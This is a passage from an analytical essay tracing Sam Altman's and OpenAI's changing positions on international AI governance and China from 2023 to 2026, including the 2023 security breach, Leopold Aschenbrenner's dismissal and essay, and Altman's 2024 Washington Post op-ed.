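Altman first testified before Congress on 16 May 2023. According to Huxiu, he proposed a new agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could revoke those licences. An American licence would bind OpenAI and Google but no laboratory in China. Altman told the senators that the United States should lead, but that effective rules would have to be global. Congress did not create the agency. He later told Axios that he had expected lawmakers to set up at least a "basic framework" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

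Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever set out the global part of the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits,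 test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help find these efforts. Companies could begin following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Weaker models would need no licences or audits.

"Governance of superintelligence" does not mention China, but one detail would have made it easier for Beijing to join the proposed agency. The post says the agency should focus on existential risk and leave each country to define "what an AI should be allowed to say". A government that censors chatbots could therefore accept inspectors without giving up censorship. The post does not explain why either Washington or Beijing would let foreigners inspect its most valuable laboratories, which is the hardest part of the scheme.

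"Governance of superintelligence" ends by asking why anyone should build such a dangerous technology. One answer, which echoes Altman's 2015 email to Musk, is that stopping it would be very hard and might take "something like a global surveillance regime". The post concludes only that "we have to get it right" and, unlike the email, names no rival.

This plan also suited OpenAI, because its GPT-4 was then the leading model and a limit on the rate of progress would have made it harder for others to catch up. Axios notes that critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting regulation that could burden smaller competitors. Altman's support for regulation had limits. On a visit to London that May, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed its proposed AI law, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). The cooperative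 language of 2023 therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as the later warnings about China.

### The speech to Beijing

On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video link to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the academy as a private non-profit organisation. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, China's science ministry and Beijing's city government supported it, and Microsoft's president had named it one of three front-runners in AI. Altman was therefore addressing an institution on the authoritarian side of the divide he described in an op-ed a year later.

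He opened the session on AI safety and alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He predicted that AGI might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within a decade, and said that with such systems emerging, "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) has the fullest account of his political remarks. He told the audience that great powers "may have their share of differences" but had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times. He cited the IAEA as an example and quoted the Chinese proverb that a journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step.

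Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) summarises two proposals by Altman. He said countries should write international norms and standards through an inclusive process, so that the same safeguards applied everywhere. He also said they should build trust, in a way that each could verify, that others were developing powerful systems safely. Verification matters because a government that slows down in return for a promise loses out if the other side breaks it.

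Altman suggested starting with scientists, who could share advances in safety more openly and widely while respecting intellectual property. He offered OpenAI's own work as an example, including scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. With the reservation about intellectual property, he was inviting Chinese researchers to work on safety without offering them the methods that made GPT-4 powerful. But safety and capability are hard to separate, because a technique that makes a model follow its users' intentions more reliably also makes it more useful.

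Altman said that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that alignment was so difficult that it "requires the best minds from around the world". In 2015 and 2016, he and Musk had discussed talent as something OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for. In Beijing, he treated foreign researchers' success as good for everyone, because an unsafe system built anywhere could harm people everywhere.

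The audience in the packed hall applauded loudly when Altman appeared on screen, according to both Synced and Global Times. A researcher who gave his surname as Zhang told Global Times that the gathering confirmed his belief that science knows no boundaries. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences was less hopeful, saying that geopolitical tensions would make it hard to agree on an international rule, though some cooperation might be possible. Eight months earlier, the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips. Global Times used the conference to criticise American attempts to separate the two countries' technology industries, and Altman's appeal was useful for that purpose, whatever he meant by it.

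ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* reported that about a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part and that representatives of Nvidia and Anthropic also spoke, so Altman's attendance was not unusual. Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines* noted that the Chinese speakers included people from Huawei and iFlytek, both of which were under American sanctions.

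Altman was addressing his hosts in Beijing during a goodwill tour of more than twenty countries and was unlikely to call them a threat, so his compliments prove little. His proposals are better evidence because they closely match what OpenAI had published on its website less than three weeks earlier. He also had little to sell in China, since ChatGPT was not available there.

### What "democratic" meant in 2023

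In the May 2023 statement, OpenAI proposed that people everywhere should "democratically decide" the limits on AI systems and their default behaviour. Altman and his colleagues admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. Three days later OpenAI announced a programme called "Democratic inputs to AI", with ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow within the law. OpenAI did not commit to adopting the results.

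One of the winners was Democratic Fine-Tuning, a project of the Meaning Alignment Institute. Its chatbot interviewed people about what ChatGPT should consider when answering a hard question, such as one from someone deciding whether to have an abortion. Participants then compared the values that others had described and judged which were wiser. The project aimed to find values that people could agree on even when they disagreed about abortion.

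"Democratic" here described a way of making decisions. In principle, people in both Shanghai and Ohio could take part, and the undemocratic alternative was for OpenAI's staff to decide by themselves. In Altman's op-ed and the 2025 filings, the word described the countries that built and controlled the AI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) is closer to the second usage. It discusses how the United States can build lasting institutions for AI safety, with federal law and a stronger federal testing agency. Elected governments can reasonably be called democratic, but relying on them is very different from asking people around the world.

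### Eleven weeks before the op-ed

On 7 May 2024 Altman took questions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (Brookings, 2024) is the full transcript. It helps show whether Altman already held the op-ed's position, because he was speaking to an American foreign-policy audience shortly before the op-ed and could have stated that position there.

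He partly agreed, saying that OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but also wanted to benefit all of humanity, including people who lived under governments it disagreed with. He said the company debated this "all the time" and had no answer. He mentioned practical trade-offs over where to build data centres and where to refuse service.

Asked about infrastructure, he said he would like a "US led coalition, but a fairly broadly inclusive one". He did not think that letting only the United States build AI data centres would work, and he would not feel good about it. He imagined each country building its own and accepting common "rules of the club" on the most catastrophic harms, as countries had with nuclear material and synthetic biology.

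The interviewer then asked what part China should play. Altman said he was embarrassed to answer in front of experts, but was "generally hopeful". He said the two sides would disagree about many important things, but that both wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and "we should try really hard" to agree on the highest-level safety issues.

American leadership was already part of Altman's position at Brookings, and he had told the Senate something similar a year earlier, so it is difficult to say that OpenAI believed in cooperation until July 2024 and in rivalry afterwards. At Brookings he recommended both cooperation and competition to Washington in the same hour. This counts against the simplest form of the audience explanation, that he recommended cooperation to the Chinese and competition to Washington. In the op-ed, he changed how much weight he gave to each and how starkly he put the choice.

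OpenAI continued to argue for cooperation after the op-ed. In November 2025, eight months after Lehane told the White House that American AI had to prevail over the CCP's, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, which asked the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and raised the possibility that "the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to improving itself.

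### Standards with an American chair

In July 2026 Altman wrote in the Financial Times that he wanted a "US-led international forum". He said it would set safety standards, assess risks impartially, restrain the commercial pressure that can lead to "unsafe racing", and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

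That last condition separates the forum from the 2023 plan, which called for an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA, with authority over both OpenAI and its foreign competitors, and named no country as leader. The 2026 forum would also act as a "governance mechanism over the labs", but one country would lead it, and others would get access to AI in return for joining. China could apply, but it would then be accepting rules from a body led by its main competitor in exchange for technology that its own companies were trying to build.

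OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 21 September 2026 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests new models, to work with other countries on technical standards for measuring an AI system's capabilities, assessing its risks and judging whether its safeguards were good enough. The standards would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the development of better AI. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* that the standards would not be licences or conditions for releasing a model, and that each government would decide whether to put them into law.

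The proposal was milder than the 2023 one, since China could adopt a shared method of measuring risk without admitting inspectors or obeying anyone. But OpenAI suggested building on an existing network of testing bodies from ten governments, which do not include China's. China could use the standards but would not have helped write them, whereas in 2023 Altman had asked for an "inclusive process".

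OpenAI also gave Washington a competitive reason to agree. It argued that geopolitical competition would depend on whose AI the world adopted as well as on who was technically ahead, and that the country driving "realistic cooperation" might win that contest. Yildirim read this as an argument that leading on safety would help the United States beat China, and thought it was OpenAI's main way of persuading Washington. That seems right, given the politics that month. Trump had objected to any slowdown, arguing that China would keep racing, so a company that wanted safety standards had to explain why they would not help China.

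The post came out at the start of a week of talks between American and Chinese officials, who were discussing a system for alerting each other to dangerous AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet that Thursday. An OpenAI executive was hopeful about the talks and called communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Like the American side, China was inviting other countries to cooperate through an organization it had founded. That summer, Xi had said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country, and China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, including Brazil and Russia.

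Two days later Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have permanent seats. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called for global standards and said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he also warned against letting any person, company or country use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, and said people had to reject that logic even when it worked in their favour. Taken at face value, the warning applies to the United States as much as to China, and it is closer to the founders' emails of 2015–2017 than to the 2025 filings.

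That month, OpenAI also pledged to press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that held back its own models. Compatibility is a modest goal, since two countries can have compatible rules without writing them together or trusting each other much.

In his October interview with Politico, according to Huxiu, Altman said he wanted the United States to have the strongest models, the most computing power and the soundest rules, but not to be the only country to benefit. He was confident that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any model inside a Chinese company. He also criticised American export controls for treating chips like uranium-enrichment centrifuges. A company can train a model in one country and send the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to another over a cable, so blocking hardware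 would not solve the long-term problem.

This is an odd argument from Altman, who had proposed an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and thought that tracking computing power "could go a long way" towards making it work. The two positions are compatible, because inspectors might find a huge training run even if they could not stop the finished model from spreading. But an agency that could monitor only training would not know who was using the finished model. By 2026 Altman was no longer asking for inspectors.

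## The 2023 security breach and the Aschenbrenner memo

OpenAI's staff learned around April 2023 that a hacker had stolen information about the company's technology, and some of them feared that China could do the same. About two months later, Altman urged scientists in Beijing to cooperate on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who joined OpenAI that year, raised the same worry about China with the board, and he lost his job in spring 2024. On 4 June 2024 he published an essay arguing that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI appeared seven weeks later, and Aschenbrenner may have influenced it.

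### The breach of early 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The breach did not become public until July 2024, when the New York Times reported it based on the accounts of two people familiar with the incident, who spoke on condition of anonymity. The report also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

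OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because they believed the hacker was a private person with "no known ties" to a foreign state and did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

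"No known ties" does not rule out ties to a foreign government, and OpenAI reached its conclusion without the agencies best placed to check it. A private thief could also sell to a government. Still, the decision to stay silent is useful evidence of how OpenAI's executives viewed the threat in 2023. Altman had reportedly warned officials in 2017 of a Chinese race to AGI, but the executives did not treat the 2023 theft as part of such a race. They may simply have stayed silent because announcing the breach would have revealed OpenAI's weak security.

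### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19. At OpenAI he worked on a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He gave his side of the dispute to a friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day as his essay.

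Aschenbrenner said he warned in a 2023 internal memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for training models). He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after "a major security incident", he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed it about security. Human resources gave him an official warning. By his account, the HR representative told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was "racist" and "unconstructive".

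In April 2024 a lawyer called Aschenbrenner in for a talk that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about AGI and security, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked about November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had refused to sign a letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI searched his digital files and fired him for leaking.

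The alleged leak was a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28. He did not think that was secret, because his team had publicly announced a four-year timetable. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked, such as telling someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

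OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment that June for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

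These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had named the security memo as its reason for firing him instead of only warning him, and when asked, he explained that OpenAI meant the warning he had already received over the memo. By his account, then, the company treated the alleged leak as a second offence. OpenAI could therefore say that it fired him for leaking, while he could say that he would have kept his job if he hadn't written the memo. They would still disagree about whether the first warning was for raising concerns about China or for going around his managers.

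The Times reported independently that Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about theft by China and other adversaries, and OpenAI accepted that he had raised security concerns. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the HR remark, the lawyer's questions, the contents of the leaked document and the memo's role in his dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi thought the leak charge looked like a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, but noted that readers had heard only one side.

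Aschenbrenner gave up equity worth nearly $1 million rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which makes it more likely that he believed what he said. But he was also launching an investment fund based on the ideas in his essay, and his story was good publicity for the fund and the essay. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that the fund had grown to more than $1.5 billion. Some colleagues told her they found him abrasive, and several said he had casually told the head of another company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the other company's head both denied this, and OpenAI fired him over a different leak.

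### Was the incident the reported breach?

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" in his interview, but he never said which incident he meant. Patel's transcript once linked Aschenbrenner's words to an online item. A footnote now says that this item was not the incident he was referring to, but it doesn't identify the item or the incident.

The dates also make it doubtful that the incident Aschenbrenner described was the reported breach. He said he wrote his memo a few weeks before the incident, and OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023. When OpenAI fired him a year later, he was just short of his "cliff", the date on which a new employee first receives shares. If OpenAI set the cliff at one year, as companies usually do, he joined in about April 2023 at the earliest, too late to have written a memo weeks before the breach. This is only an inference,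 because his contract may have been unusual. If it is right, OpenAI had at least two serious incidents, and the public knows the details of only one.

### Why weights and training methods need different protection

A model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips to run the model can use it without paying for the research or training, and can remove its safety restrictions. Someone who steals training methods still has to pay for a training run, but can reuse the methods in later models.

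In "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that in 2024 protecting training methods from theft was more urgent than protecting model weights. He thought GPT-4's weights would not help China much. Weights would matter enormously once a model could do AI research, because a thief could set copies of it to work on building something better, but American laboratories were already developing the methods needed to train such a model. He expected the laboratories to run short of training text, so that further progress would depend on new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

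Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. A laboratory whose methods are two years ahead therefore has the equivalent of 10 times as many chips, and one four years ahead has the equivalent of 100 times as many. He thought export controls might have tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs. By these figures, leaking one year's worth of methods would cancel out the controls.

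The calculation assumes that China could not find the methods by itself. Patel objected that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, so secrecy might gain only a few months. Aschenbrenner replied that even six months could be decisive once AI was improving itself. He also cited Enrico Fermi, who during the Second World War reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could be used in making an atomic bomb. A German physicist had measured graphite incorrectly, and because no published result corrected him, the German project wasted its effort on heavy water. But Fermi's secrecy mattered so much only because the Germans had made that mistake.

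Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Seven months after the essay, DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning. The release counts against his expectation that American laboratories would by default be years ahead. He could answer that somebody had leaked the methods, but R1 is equally good evidence for Patel's view that others would discover them.

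To protect model weights, Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. He also wanted encryption built into the chips and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. The machines that run models for customers would need the same protection as those that train them, which is awkward for a company whose customers reach its models over the internet.

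None of this protects an idea that a researcher can explain in conversation. To protect such ideas, Aschenbrenner proposed limiting the details of each breakthrough to the few dozen people who needed them, then vetting and monitoring those people. He pointed out that trading firms keep their strategies secret for years, even though an employee could reveal most of them in an hour. But he thought private companies would need the government's help to withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence.

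The best-documented theft Aschenbrenner cited happened at Google. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China (Fortune, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, but its DeepMind laboratory rated itself at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 was the minimum for resisting the most capable states.

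Stronger security can interfere with hiring and research. American law does not allow OpenAI to reject people because of their nationality, and its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", which came "with some risks". *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner accepted some delay. He wrote that a laboratory that slowed its work by 10% might lose ground to competitors, but that the country would gain if every laboratory did the same. By this reasoning, OpenAI's rivalry with Google gave it a reason to neglect security against China.

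### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, starts from the claim that AGI is plausible by 2027 if recent trends continue. He argues that AGI could then do the work of AI researchers and quickly produce superintelligence. In the section "The Free World Must Prevail", he turns to who gets superintelligence first.

Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

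Aschenbrenner thought China could still win by stealing American methods and building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. He also thought a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robots would obey him, whereas the soldiers and police past dictators needed might turn against them. He wrote that he supported democracy because he did not know which values were right, and free societies could correct their errors. His concern about dictatorship resembles the 2017 fear of an "AGI dictatorship" among OpenAI's founders, though they worried about Hassabis or Musk rather than the Chinese Communist Party.

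Aschenbrenner and Brockman both thought a close race would be the most dangerous outcome, but they drew different conclusions. In his 2018 "better red than dead" email, Brockman said OpenAI should be willing to lose. Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to get so far ahead that the race would no longer be close. He argued that with a two-year lead they could stop for six months to solve a safety problem, but with a two-month lead they could not. Once it was clear that China would lose, he wanted the United States to offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

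Aschenbrenner dismissed the kind of early agreement that OpenAI had proposed in 2023 as "fanciful". He argued that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither had much to gain by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, either side would gain so much by cheating that neither could trust the other.

Patel asked Aschenbrenner why the United States should not seek cooperation with China from the start. Aschenbrenner said that much of the essay was descriptive and that he would welcome a deal. He admitted that the Chinese government probably did not yet grasp the importance of AGI, and told Patel that he would not want to "wake up the CCP more". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much work on AI safety, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

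The argument also depends heavily on timing. If AGI takes decades, or does not lead quickly to superintelligence, a lead of a year or two matters much less and there is more time to negotiate. In August 2024, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But a short timetable does not prove that racing is wise, because it also leaves less time to make a superintelligent system safe.

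### Security at OpenAI after the essay

On 13 June 2024, nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone had joined its board. He was a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, which handle electronic spying and cyber warfare. He would also join the board's new Safety and Security Committee. The announcement listed protecting "our sensitive model weights" among the company's central tasks, but did not mention China, Aschenbrenner or the breach. The essay is unlikely to have prompted the appointment, because companies rarely find and appoint a director in nine days. The memo could have contributed, but no source connects it to the appointment.

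The following week the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had begun screening staff and applicants more strictly over fears of Chinese espionage, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Google's involvement suggests that both companies were responding to a common cause, such as warnings from American officials, rather than to one employee's memo.

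By then OpenAI also had a direct reason to worry. In May 2024 it received a tip that a group known as SweetSpecter was sending malicious emails to some of its employees, according to its *SweetSpecter* (2024). The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. The attached file, if opened, displayed a list of error messages while installing software that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts.

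OpenAI disclosed the phishing attempt in October 2024 and blamed a "suspected China-based adversary", citing an assessment by an unnamed source. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, wrote that the news revived concern about Beijing's interest in American AI secrets. However, a group based in China does not necessarily work for the government, and OpenAI did not say that this one did. Unlike after the successful 2023 breach, the company published the details and stressed the link to China. Disclosure was also easier this time because the failed attack showed that OpenAI's defences had worked.

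The biggest changes came in 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been strengthening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI added biometric checks at its offices, vetted staff more thoroughly and hired more security specialists. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reports that the company kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and that employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared for it.

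These measures resemble what Aschenbrenner had recommended, but they are also standard ways to protect secrets. A person close to OpenAI's security team told the Financial Times that the DeepSeek episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which does not require entering an office or stealing a file. OpenAI added separate defences against distillation.

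In April 2026 a group of US senators sent identical letters to OpenAI, Google and seven other companies about the risk of Chinese espionage. They asked how the companies vetted and monitored staff with privileged access, and how many PRC nationals they employed, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him in 2023 for raising the same issue.

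### Did Aschenbrenner influence Altman?

Altman could have encountered Aschenbrenner's ideas in several ways before July 2024. Some of OpenAI's leaders had read the memo, and a former employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed themes from the essay in a talk at a company meeting. But no published message or testimony shows that Altman read either document or that either one changed his mind.

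Altman's appeals to rivalry with China also predate Aschenbrenner's essay. He reportedly made them in briefings to officials in 2017, and he called for American leadership at the Senate in 2023 and at Brookings four weeks before the essay appeared. Aschenbrenner himself complained in the essay that the leading laboratories "emphasize that American leadership on AGI will be decisive for US national security" while neglecting their own security, so by his own account the argument was already familiar inside the industry. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well.

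Others had already warned about espionage. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen called American AI laboratories the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" and assumed that China was already downloading their research every night. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). Andreessen sarcastically concluded that the government should nationalise OpenAI, to mock people who defended the company's secrecy. Aschenbrenner quoted the security warning in his essay as a serious assessment.

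OpenAI largely did not adopt the ideas that set Aschenbrenner apart from other people who wanted America to lead. He called an early safety treaty fanciful, but OpenAI kept proposing international cooperation through 2025 and 2026. He also opposed building major AI data centres in dictatorships, and had challenged OpenAI's leaders about such partnerships while he worked there. Less than a year after his essay, OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates.

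In the same interview, he told Patel that several people had described to him what appears to be the "countries plan", the proposed bidding war between governments. The New Yorker reported on the plan almost two years later. He had not seen the document and may have heard the story from the same people who later spoke to the magazine, so his remark adds little independent support for its report. But it shows that he distrusted what OpenAI's leaders said about national interest and did not think they had come to share his views.

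The essay may have influenced Altman indirectly, through the readers of his op-ed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, thought when he read the essay that someone in national security would conclude "This requires action", and Goldman reported that officials did pass it around. If Washington was already discussing AI in these terms that summer, Altman had a reason to use them even if he had never opened the essay. That could explain why he named China, but it is a guess about his motives. The op-ed's call for stronger security at American AI companies may have a more direct source, since OpenAI had learned two months earlier that a suspected Chinese group was trying to break into its employees' computers.

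## Altman's July 2024 op-ed

Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He wrote that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI, and that it was "time to decide which path to take". Axios (2024) reported that when he previewed the piece by phone the day before, he complained that the White House and Congress were not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said.

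### The argument and the evidence for it

Altman's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will give great power to whoever leads in it.
2. Either the United States and its allies will lead and spread the benefits, or authoritarian governments and movements will use AI to expand their own power. "There is no third option."
3. The United States is ahead but could lose its lead.
4. Authoritarian leaders would use AI to entrench themselves at home and threaten other countries.
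5. The United States must therefore lead a global coalition that keeps democratic AI in front.

To show how much power was at stake, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world", according to Ma. Putin said this in September 2017, in a lesson to open the Russian school year. Altman left out the rest of what Putin said. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the world if it led. Putin's promise is worth little. He was also no expert on AI, so his remark shows only that a hostile leader thought AI was important. Meyer compared Putin's warning about monopoly to the fears of Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI because he thought Google might be the monopolist.

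Altman cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as evidence that the American lead was insecure. China's State Council issued the plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about it the next day. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) quotes the plan's goal as making China the "world's primary AI innovation center". A seven-year-old government target was weak evidence of how far China's laboratories had got by 2024. Triolo and Goodrich also noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so some of the effort that Altman attributed to authoritarian governments was ordinary business investment.

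Altman was right, however, that the American lead in AI was not guaranteed. DeepSeek released R1 six months after the op-ed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, reached the level of the best American models.

Altman predicted that authoritarian regimes would keep "a close hold" on AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to "cement their own power". If they took the lead in AI, he wrote, they would force companies in the United States and elsewhere to share user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens and build "next-generation cyberweapons". The predictions about spying and cyberweapons are plausible, since governments of many kinds already use computers for both. The claim about user data is harder to follow, because a government can demand data from companies on its territory whether or not it leads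 in AI, and leading would not give it legal power over companies elsewhere.

The prediction about a close hold has held up poorly so far. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights and run it. Most major Chinese AI companies release models this way, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, while OpenAI had released two and Anthropic none. This does not completely refute Altman, because the companies are separate from the Chinese government, which could order them to stop, and a state can allow exports of a model while using it to watch its own people. But he distinguished the two kinds of AI partly by who has access, and the leading Chinese companies have been more open than OpenAI in that respect.

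Someone could accept all four premises and still reject Altman's conclusion. If authoritarian AI is dangerous, a treaty that limits everyone might be safer than a race to stay ahead, provided each side could check that the other was complying. The conclusion also depends on racing not making AI more dangerous, a risk that OpenAI's 2018 Charter had warned about.

### The four proposals

Altman wrote that American government and industry had to "get four big things right". The first was security. He wanted companies, with the government's help, to better defend their networks and data centres so that hackers could not steal model weights or training data. Earlier that month, The New York Times had revealed OpenAI's 2023 breach, so the problem was real and embarrassing. Government help would also protect the property OpenAI's income depends on.

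Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, thought it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI but not about those companies "stealing training data from the people who created it". GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quoted her post.

Altman next asked for infrastructure, which he said "is destiny when it comes to AI". He argued that laying fibre-optic and coaxial cables early had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He wanted policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centres and power plants. In his interview with Axios, he also wanted state governments to help with "data centers and power and water and manufacturing".

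OpenAI stood to gain more from this than from anything else on the list, because it needs enormous computing power to train its models and serve its customers. The comparison with broadband makes the proposal look slightly better than it is, because almost any business can send data over a cable, while the largest AI data centres mainly serve the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

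His third request, "commercial diplomacy", covered American rules for the AI industry abroad. He wanted "clarity" about export controls and foreign investment, and rules on which chips, training data and code companies could keep in the data centres that other countries were racing to build. With clear rules, OpenAI would know where it could build, what it could sell there and whose money it could accept.

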